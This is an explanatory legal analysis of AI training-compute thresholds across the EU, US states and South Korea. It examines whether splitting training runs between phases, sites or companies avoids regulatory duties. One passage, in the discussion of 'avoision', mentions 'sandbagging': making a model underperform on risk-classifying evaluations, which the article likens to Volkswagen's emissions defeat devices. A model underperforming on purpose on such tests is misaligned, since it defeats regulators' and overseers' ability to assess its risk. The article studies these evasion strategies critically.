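# Splitting AI training under compute thresholds: lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion

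## Compute thresholds, split training runs, and the line between avoidance and evasion

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law places duties on an AI model's developer or presumes that the model carries serious risks. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set theirs at 10^26. A developer whose planned model would cross a threshold can divide the training between periods, places, companies or separate models so that each part stays below it. A split run is training that the developer has divided but that serves one final model. Whether splitting makes a legal difference depends on how each statute counts computation and on what the developer tells the regulator. It may also depend on an older argument, mostly from tax law, about how far people may arrange their affairs to escape a rule.

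### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. This total is different from a processor's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips a week. In practice it would take longer, because chips run well below their rated speed during training.

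For language models there is a simpler estimate that ignores the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used.

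The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it uses only two figures, and a developer normally chooses both before training starts. A developer therefore usually knows in advance whether a run will exceed a threshold.

The largest share of the operations has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a broad body of data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for instance to make it follow instructions. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase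 in training compute. The percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so counting only pre-training leaves out more compute than it did then.

Model merging combines the trained weights of several models into one model, in the simplest case by averaging them. The merging itself takes almost no compute. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, giving the student much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute.

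### Why legislators chose compute

In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 introduced the regulatory threshold of 10^26 training operations, requiring companies to notify the government of models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the idea of a compute threshold had spread.

Compute appeals to regulators largely for practical reasons. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts its data. Better prediction tends to bring broader abilities, some of which are dangerous if misused. Regulators would rather measure those abilities directly, but tests are slow, open to dispute, and impossible to run before the model exists. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The companies that rent out the hardware can check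 the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold exempts small firms without a separate rule about size.

Heim and Koessler, who set out these advantages, call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They want thresholds to serve as a first filter that brings models to the regulator's attention, after which closer evaluation determines what safeguards each model needs. They were partly responding to Sara Hooker, who had questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds may soon become outdated. Her second concern is credible because, as training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute, and a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

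Heim and Koessler also count difficulty of circumvention among the advantages of compute thresholds. They reason that a developer who cuts compute to get under the threshold generally ends up with a weaker and therefore less risky model. That is true of a developer who trains less, but not of one who performs all the operations and arranges for them to count separately, because the final model is just as strong. A threshold therefore has this advantage only if the law adds the parts together.

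### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Threshold | Status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | A presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
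| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A transparency report at release and reports of safety incidents; for large developers, also a published safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the Californian duties |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | A transparency report and incident reports; for large developers, also a disclosure statement, a safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
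| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus two further criteria: state-of-the-art technology, and risks with a wide and serious effect on life, safety or basic rights | In force since 22 January 2026 | A duty to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, and to run a risk-management system |
| US FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 | Introduced 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees; not enacted | A transparency report and incident reports; for larger developers, also a framework, an audit and registration; for the largest, ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |

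The EU threshold in the first row creates only a presumption, so a provider (the EU's term for the company that is responsible for a model; American laws say "developer") can try to persuade the Commission that a model above 10^25 does not pose systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a large scale. The American laws have no such step, so a model above 10^26 is a "frontier model" and the duties apply.

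In the American laws, however, only the lighter duties depend on compute alone. The heavier ones also depend on revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it does not need a framework or an audit. Splitting a run would therefore free a large company from more duties than a small one. A company with one model above 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, so keeping its next model below the threshold would take that model out of the framework, but the law would still cover the company.

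The three state laws are similar. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois was the third state to act and the first to require yearly outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

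Congress may replace that standard. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which covered topics from workforce training to frontier models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require transparency and incident reporting from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers, and restrict state regulation for three years. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the same framework. The act's upper tiers depend on both revenue and spending, counting affiliates. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds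 are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the bill would displace.

The bill's prospects are unclear. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a committee vote in September. On 19 November Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline for separate AI safety legislation. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the compute threshold would stay at 10^26 for the time being. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, but could not lower it to cover developers who had learned to build strong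 models with less compute.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Tax lawyers have long distinguished avoidance from evasion. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs, without false statements or concealment, so that a duty does not arise, for example by choosing a tax-free savings account. Evasion means escaping an existing duty through false statements, concealment or deliberate failure to report, for example by leaving cash sales out of a shop's books. The same distinction applies to compute thresholds. A developer who plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations but trains a smaller model after reading the Californian law has avoided the duty. A developer who completes the planned run but reports 9 × 10^25 operations has evaded it.

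A developer's legal duties can arise before its training run reaches the compute threshold. California's definition of a frontier developer, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the qualifying amount of computing power. Under that wording, a developer that plans to use enough computing power may be covered from the first day of training.

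Some conduct is not clearly avoidance or evasion, and writers on tax combined the two words into "avoision" to name it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the idea to the EU AI Act. It counts conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against the law's intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. It sorts avoision into three tiers by how far the firm remains exposed to the Act.

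In the first tier, the firm tries to leave the Act's scope. It might place a human between the AI's output and the European customer so it can argue that no AI output was used in the EU. In the second, the firm accepts that the Act covers this kind of technology but claims an exemption, for instance by presenting commercial work as scientific research. The paper's historical parallel is Japan's whaling fleet, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. In the third tier, the firm stays under the Act but arranges for its model, or itself, to fall into a category with lighter duties. Avoiding compute thresholds belongs in this tier because the provider of a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP still has duties, but fewer of them.

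Yew and colleagues call the compute version "FLOP-gaming" and give it three forms: building small models that perform like large ones, distilling a model below the threshold from one above it, and training across many devices so that the total compute becomes hard to measure. A developer with a better small model has used less compute, and if the model is as risky as a larger one, the problem is with using compute as a proxy for risk. Training across many devices, by contrast, doesn't change the number of operations. Yew and colleagues say it gives developers a reasonable excuse for not knowing the total. That excuse seems weak when a developer knows the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), since 6 × N × D doesn't depend on the number of devices.

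Another problem with their definition is that it requires compliance with the letter of the law, which makes all avoision lawful, when the dispute is often over what the letter requires. They concede that no court has yet interpreted the Act and that some of their strategies may not work. One of their own comparisons shows how close avoision can be to evasion. They liken "sandbagging", in which a developer makes a model underperform on the tests that would classify it as risky, to the devices that cut Volkswagen cars' emissions during inspections, over which Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes. For split runs, it is safer to use "avoision" more loosely, for conduct whose place between avoidance and evasion is disputed.

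The cost of compliance also seems a weak motive for splitting a run. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost as much as €400,000, or add as much as 17% to development costs. The first sum is trivial compared with the tens of millions of dollars that a training run at the threshold costs, and the second is an upper estimate for AI projects in general. A developer who splits a run is probably less concerned with avoiding paperwork than with avoiding a public safety framework that others can hold it to, auditors on its premises, and incidents on record with a regulator.

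### A model that needs 1.6T

Let T be the threshold in force, 10^25 operations in the EU or 10^26 in California. A developer wants a model that needs 1.6T operations to train. In the EU that is 1.6 × 10^25 operations, enough to train about 133 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The developer considers five ways of dividing the work.

1. Two phases. The developer trains the model for 0.9T, stops, and later continues with the same weights for another 0.7T.
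2. Two sites. Two data centres train the model together, each performing 0.8T and exchanging updates as they go. Training across sites in this way is technically possible.
3. Two companies. One company trains the model for 0.9T and hands over the weights, and a second company trains it for a further 0.7T.
4. Four component models. The developer trains four models for 0.4T each and merges them into one.
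5. Teacher and student. The developer trains a teacher for 1.2T and never releases it, then spends 0.4T on a student, which it does release.

Each plan adds up to 1.6T, but the resulting models are not equally capable. With two phases, two sites or two companies, every operation goes into one set of weights, so the final model should be about as capable as one from a single run. Merging four 0.4T models by averaging their weights does not necessarily match one 1.6T model, and it tends to fail unless the four started from the same model. A student model is usually somewhat less capable than its teacher, though it may come close on the tasks that matter to the developer.

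The fifth plan is also the only one in which a single piece exceeds T by itself. Training the teacher takes 1.2T, but no customer ever uses it. The student that reaches the market takes 0.4T, of which 0.05T goes to running the teacher to write the student's training data and 0.35T to training the student on that data. The compute behind the released model is therefore 0.35T, 0.4T or 1.6T, depending on which of these operations count toward it.

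## One developer splitting a run across phases and sites

The EU and California both add together the compute one developer uses to train a model. A model that needs 1.6T counts as a 1.6T model even if the developer trains it in two phases or at two data centres. Splitting the training over time can still affect when the duties begin, and the texts don't settle some cases, such as training that continues after release. Splitting it between sites matters only under rules that apply to computing clusters, cloud customers or chips.

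### What the EU adds together

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds the 10^25 threshold. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts toward the total. Neither provision makes an exception for pauses in training.

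The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission approved their content on 18 July 2025, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, dates their formal enactment to November 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably a typo rather than a sign of a revised text. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties and intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider who counts compute differently should expect a dispute.

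For the Commission, a model's life begins at the start of the "large pre-training run". Everything the provider does to the model from then on, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad view because techniques such as merging and distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. As a result, a developer cannot restart the count by giving the product of phase two a new name or version number. (If another company does the later training and is not acting for the provider, a different test applies, which compares its compute with one third of the original.)

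The 0.9T used in phase one counts even if the developer calls that phase an experiment and says the model's life began with phase two. Under the guidelines, small experimental runs may come before the large one, but when a model starts from existing weights, the compute that trained those weights counts. Phase two starts from the weights of phase one, so this rule applies.

Under the general rule, providers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission says no list could be complete because training methods change too fast, but it gives examples of compute that should and should not be included.

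| Use of compute | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, in one phase or several | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Training of earlier weights from which the model starts | Yes |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No, if purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research that leads to better training techniques | No, if it helps only through what people learn from it |
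| Failed experiments in generating training data | No, if the developer discards the results |
| Training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

The exclusions also include publicly accessible synthetic data and the teacher models used in distillation. Both matter more for combined and derived models than for a run split into phases.

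The research exclusion covers only compute that improves the model through "lessons learnt by humans". Suppose a developer trains twenty small trial models at 0.015T each to find the best mixture of data, deletes them all, and trains the real model from scratch for 0.9T. The trials used 0.3T, but only the final 0.9T counts. If the developer instead keeps the best trial model and trains it for another 0.9T, that trial's compute also counts, and the total is 0.915T. The other nineteen trials are still excluded. The exclusion clearly doesn't cover a first phase of 0.9T whose weights go straight into the second phase.

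*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) starts from a broader principle, that developers should count all of a project's costs. Taken literally, that would add the deleted trials and bring the total to 1.2T. The Commission's narrower count is easier to apply, because research often benefits many models and a developer would otherwise have to divide its compute among them. But the narrower count also leaves out compute that plainly helps. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists reward models among the methods that can use significant compute and improve a model's capabilities but often go uncounted.

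### Later training after release, and several products from one base

Recital 111 refers to activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". If the developer in the example releases its model at 0.9T and then trains it for another 0.7T, it could argue that the second phase doesn't count toward the total because it came after deployment.

That argument is weak, though no court has ruled on it. The recital introduces its examples with "includes", which leaves room for others, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot narrow it. The improved version is also deployed separately, after both phases. The European Commission expects providers to track their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which would make little sense if the count stopped at the first release.

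The case is harder when a developer trains one base model and makes two versions of it. If the base model takes 0.8T and versions for programmers and scientists each take another 0.15T, each version has used 0.95T, but the developer has used 1.1T altogether. If both versions count as the same model, as the Commission's broad definition suggests, the total exceeds T. If the count covers only compute that contributed to a given version's capabilities, neither version exceeds it. The second reading seems better, because the programmers' version gained nothing from the scientists' training, and the threshold is meant to identify capable models. The guidelines do not settle which reading is correct, so a developer with figures like these would be wise to ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

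The broad definition can also help a developer. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that extra time to such models throughout their lifecycle. A developer who released a 0.9T model in early 2025 and trained it for another 0.7T in 2026 would therefore appear to keep the later deadline, while the provider of a new model trained with the same total compute would have had to comply at once.

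### What California and other jurisdictions add together

California's SB 53 counts later training in its definition of a frontier model. Under the statute's text, as reproduced in the AGORA database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the compute total "shall include computing for the original training run". It also includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model.

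A second phase of pre-training is not fine-tuning in the usual sense, but its compute still seems to count toward the total. If the phase continues the original run, it counts as part of that run. If it is something new, 0.7T of further training is surely a material modification. In either case, the 0.9T and the 0.7T add up to 1.6T.

Unlike the EU guidelines, the Californian clause has no list of exclusions, and it does not mention evaluations, discarded experiments or reward models. Evaluations do not train anything, so they probably fall outside a definition based on the computing power used to train a model. Reward models are less certain, because a developer needs them for reinforcement learning but trains them separately. California counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so changing the number format does not reduce the total. The EU threshold refers only to floating-point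 operations, though the Commission counts them equally, whatever their precision.

New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act follow the Californian model, so all three states should treat a run in two phases the same way. South Korea's AI Basic Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, which also suggests adding the compute from both phases. However, the Korean compute threshold is only one of three conditions, and it is the one a developer would be trying to avoid by splitting a run.

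The revoked US Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. Epoch AI describes the order's method as adding pre-training and post-training compute, which is the natural reading because fine-tuning is a kind of training. But a company could have argued that "trained" meant only the original run, an argument the Californian clause rules out.

### When the duties begin

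In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Developers usually know the total training compute in advance, so they normally know that a model will cross the threshold before it does. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, and it should include any later phases the provider already plans.

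If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week notification period begins. The provider reports the figure to two significant digits, for example 1.6 × 10^25, and explains how it calculated it. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during and after training, and must notify once it can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is reasonably likely.

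The heavier duties, to assess and reduce systemic risks, start at a different time from the duty to notify. They normally begin when the model actually meets the condition, which in the two-phase example happens 0.1T into phase two. Contesting the presumption in the notification does not suspend these duties.

California has no equivalent of this notice, but its definition of a frontier developer can apply early. The words "initiated the training of" and "intends to use" seem to cover a developer who plans both phases from the first day of phase one.

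A court would probably hold that a person initiates the training of a frontier model by starting a run meant to produce one. The wording leaves some doubt because the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this means no frontier model exists until training has passed that figure, so nobody can have "initiated the training of" one before then. But that reading would give the words "intends to use" almost no effect, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless.

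Being covered early has little effect on a small company, because its transparency report is due only at release. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, even before it releases a model. The "intends to use" wording therefore matters most for a large company training its first model above the threshold.

The table follows a developer who plans both phases from the start.

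| Stage | Operations so far | EU, where T = 10^25 | California, where T = 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer estimates 1.6T | 0 | It must notify within two weeks | No effect before training starts |
| Phase one starts | Just above 0 | It monitors its compute | It probably becomes a frontier developer |
| Phase one ends | 0.9T | No presumption of high-impact capabilities yet | Releasing this version would require no transparency report |
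| Phase two passes T | Just above T | The systemic-risk duties begin | The model is now a frontier model |
| The developer releases the model | 1.6T | The duties continue | It must publish a transparency report |

The two columns describe models of very different sizes. A model trained with 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is 1.6T in California, is at sixteen times the EU threshold. Its first phase would use 9 × 10^25 operations, nine times the EU threshold. Splitting the run only to stay under California's threshold would therefore gain the developer nothing in the EU, even if the EU counted each phase separately.

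### A second phase that nobody planned

Developers often decide to continue training only after they have seen how a model performs. Suppose a company plans a run of 0.9T, completes it and releases the model in January. In June its board approves another 0.7T, to start in September. The earlier 0.9T still counts, so the new total will be 1.6T. In the EU, the June decision makes the crossing foreseeable, and the company must notify within two weeks of that decision. It did nothing wrong in January, because it had neither crossed the threshold nor had reason to expect that it would.

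California's rule depends on the developer's intention, but the result is similar. The company was not a frontier developer in January, and it probably becomes one in September, when it starts training that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. In both places, not having planned the later training from the start delays the duties but does not give the company a second allowance of T.

Conditional plans are more difficult. Suppose the company plans to run the second phase if the first goes well, and thinks it probably will. Under the Commission's test, it should notify before phase one because it is already reasonably likely to cross the threshold. Under the Californian wording, it could say that it had not yet decided on the second phase and so did not "intend" to run it. But in *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who meant to kill only if the driver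 resisted had the intent that the federal carjacking statute required. That was a criminal case about a very different statute, so it shows only that a conditional intention can still count as intent.

The second phase may also consist of many small steps. A developer with a model at 0.9T might add 0.02T of training every month. After five months the total is exactly T, which is not above the threshold, and the sixth update takes it to 1.02T. No single update looks important, but a developer with a regular schedule can predict the crossing months ahead. The EU's monitoring duty is useful in cases like this. California leaves developers to keep their own running total.

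A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model without the provider's cooperation. BioDiritto puts the maximum fine for breaching the general-purpose model rules at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. It would probably question a company that reported an unplanned second phase a few days late before considering a fine.

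### If the threshold changes between phases

The EU threshold may change while a developer is between phases. The European Commission can amend it through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it must do so when technological developments make this necessary.

Most of the pressure to change the threshold has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated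 regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had still not committed to updating it, although tens of models were likely to cross it in the following months. The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026.

The prospect of a higher threshold would give some developers a lawful reason to delay training. A company with a model at 0.9 × 10^25 could postpone its second phase until the Commission had raised the threshold to, say, 5 × 10^25, and then train up to 1.6 × 10^25 without crossing it. If it ran that phase while the old threshold still applied, it would owe the notification and the other duties in the meantime.

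California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can work out their status before training starts, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature would have to act on the recommendations to change the definitions.

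### Why a second site does not change the total

Under a rule that counts operations per model, training at two sites instead of one has no effect on the total, as the European Commission's method for estimating compute from hardware makes plain:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × average share of peak speed achieved

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the chips have different speeds, it uses a weighted average. The formula has no term for the building or country where the chips are located.

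A site with 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second. In a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, it performs 8 × 10^24 operations, which is 0.8T in the EU. Two such sites training one model reach 1.6 × 10^25 in the same time. One site with 40,000 chips would reach the same total, as would one site with 20,000 chips running for twenty-three days. California's threshold is ten times larger, but operations are added up in the same way because its definition also depends on the computing power used to train the model.

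Moving one of the sites abroad does not avoid the AI Act either, because the Act applies to providers who place a model on the EU market, wherever they are established. A developer that keeps the finished model to itself may still be covered. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope.

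### Rules for clusters, cloud customers and chips

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that "compute" can mean the hardware or the amount of computation used to train a model. When a developer divides a run between sites, a legal limit on hardware can apply differently from a limit on computation.

Besides its threshold for models, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large computing clusters. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That takes about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. A company with 120,000 such chips in one data centre would have had to report the cluster even if it never trained a large model. If it had split them evenly between two data centres, it would have had no cluster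 to report.

That division would not have exempted a model from the order. At 40% of peak speed, one of the smaller clusters could perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in about 77 days, enough to put the resulting model above the order's separate threshold for models. The cluster rule was meant to let the government know where large amounts of computing power existed before anyone used it. Splitting the hardware could defeat that purpose without changing the total number of operations used to train the model.

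In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter. Companies would have reported clusters above a similar limit and training runs above 10^26 operations, including those they planned for the next six months. The proposal never became a final rule. Because it counted operations per training run rather than per model, it would have raised the question of whether a run that stops and later resumes with the same weights is one run or two.

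The order also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. A cloud company knows how much computing power it sells a customer, but not necessarily how much that customer buys elsewhere. If a customer splits a 1.6T training run evenly between two cloud companies, each may know of only 0.8T. Such a rule works for a divided run only if someone combines the reports or the customer has to declare the total.

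Current US export law also depends on the hardware and who uses it. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Applying the rule does not require knowing how many operations went into a particular model. A Chinese developer who trained one model at two foreign data centres could therefore raise a licensing question at only one of them, while the EU would count the operations from both.

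## Splitting a run between companies

When two companies share the training of a model, a regulator has to decide whose operations they are as well as add them up. Suppose company A trains a model for 0.9T and hands the weights to company B, which trains it for another 0.7T and releases it. In the EU, B would probably have to notify the Commission of a 1.6T model. In California, perhaps neither company would have any duties. B's duty in the EU also becomes doubtful if it adds only 0.29T, because a company can change someone else's model to some extent before becoming responsible for it.

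### Who counts as the provider in the EU

Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Having a model developed includes hiring a contractor to train it. If company A pays company B to train a model and A then releases it, the European Commission considers A the provider. Work done on a provider's behalf counts as part of the same model as the provider's own work, so B's training operations count toward A's total.

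In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission looks for the company under whose authority the training takes place, and treats contracts as one factor among several. It accepts that the company doing the training may not be the one that controls the project contractually, economically or technically. A contract that calls B an independent partner would therefore count for little if A chose the data, paid for the chips and took back the model weights.

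The provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. If three members each contribute 0.5T to one model, the provider must report a 1.5T model. Nothing in the guidelines lets the members count only their own shares.

Who controls the weights also matters. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API, an interface that lets them use the model without having a copy of it. The customer supplies the data and pays for the training, but the original company keeps the weights. The Commission may then decide that the original provider, rather than the customer, is modifying the model.

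The table applies these rules to a model that A trains for 0.9T and B trains for a further 0.29T.

| Relationship between A and B | Likely provider of the final model | Compute that counts |
|---|---|---|
| A hires B for the extra training, then releases the model | A | 1.19T |
| B hires A to train the base, finishes the model and releases it | B | 1.19T |
| Both train for a consortium, which releases the model | Usually the coordinator | 1.19T |
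| B fine-tunes through an API while A keeps the weights | Possibly A | 1.19T if A is the provider |
| B takes A's published weights and trains them for its own purposes | Depends on the one-third rule | Unsettled |

The guidelines have no separate rule for companies in the same group. A subsidiary that trains a model on its parent's instructions would most naturally be seen as acting on the parent's behalf, so a group gains little by moving phase two to a subsidiary. The answer is less clear if the subsidiary really runs its own projects.

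Handing over the weights can create duties. If A supplies its model to B in the EU in the course of business, A has placed the model on the market, even if the public cannot use it yet. At 0.9T, A then has the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider, such as keeping technical documentation, but not the systemic-risk duties.

### The one-third rule

In the table's last row, B is a downstream modifier, an independent company that changes another company's model. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modifier used more than a third as much compute as was used to train the original model.

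The limit is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed limit would have allowed much less retraining of a large model than of a small one. If the number of parameters stays the same, a third of the compute covers a third as many tokens, and the modifier of a model trained on 18 trillion tokens reaches the limit after another 6 trillion. When the Commission published the guidelines in 2025, it expected few modifications to exceed the limit and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

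In the example at the start of this section, B adds 0.7T, which is more than a third of A's 0.9T, so B becomes the provider of the modified model. The model's total should be 1.6T, because the guidelines count the compute behind any existing weights a model starts from. Recital 109, which limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, does not let B count only its own 0.7T toward the 10^25 threshold. The Commission applies that recital to documentation, the copyright policy and the summary of training data.

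If A's model already carried systemic risk and B exceeds the one-third threshold, B becomes the provider of the modified model. B must then notify the Commission, which presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

The two limits count compute differently. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute, which also includes generating private synthetic data. Suppose B spends 0.29T on updates and another 0.1T on generating its own training data. B seems to stay below a third of A's 0.9T, although the finished model's cumulative total is 1.29T.

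### When the original figure is unknown

B may not know how much compute A used. According to the European Commission's general FAQ, providers must record their computational resources in the documentation they keep for the authorities. The FAQ's list of what they must give downstream companies includes architecture and training data, but not compute.

If B cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the fallback limit for an original model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24). For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22), because 10^23 is the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

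The fallback makes a large difference near the systemic-risk threshold. If B knows that A used 9 × 10^24 operations, it can add up to 3 × 10^24 without exceeding a third of A's total. If B has no idea what A used, its limit is about 90 times lower. B therefore has a strong reason to get the figure from A, or at least to estimate it reasonably. If B has the weights, it can count the parameters, so for an estimate it mainly needs to know how many tokens A trained on.

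### Composer 2, a modifier that outspent the base

At least one company has already exceeded a third. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. At launch it did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but it confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing base models on coding knowledge and other measures. Cursor then continued pre-training on a large body of data, mostly code, and applied reinforcement learning on software tasks.

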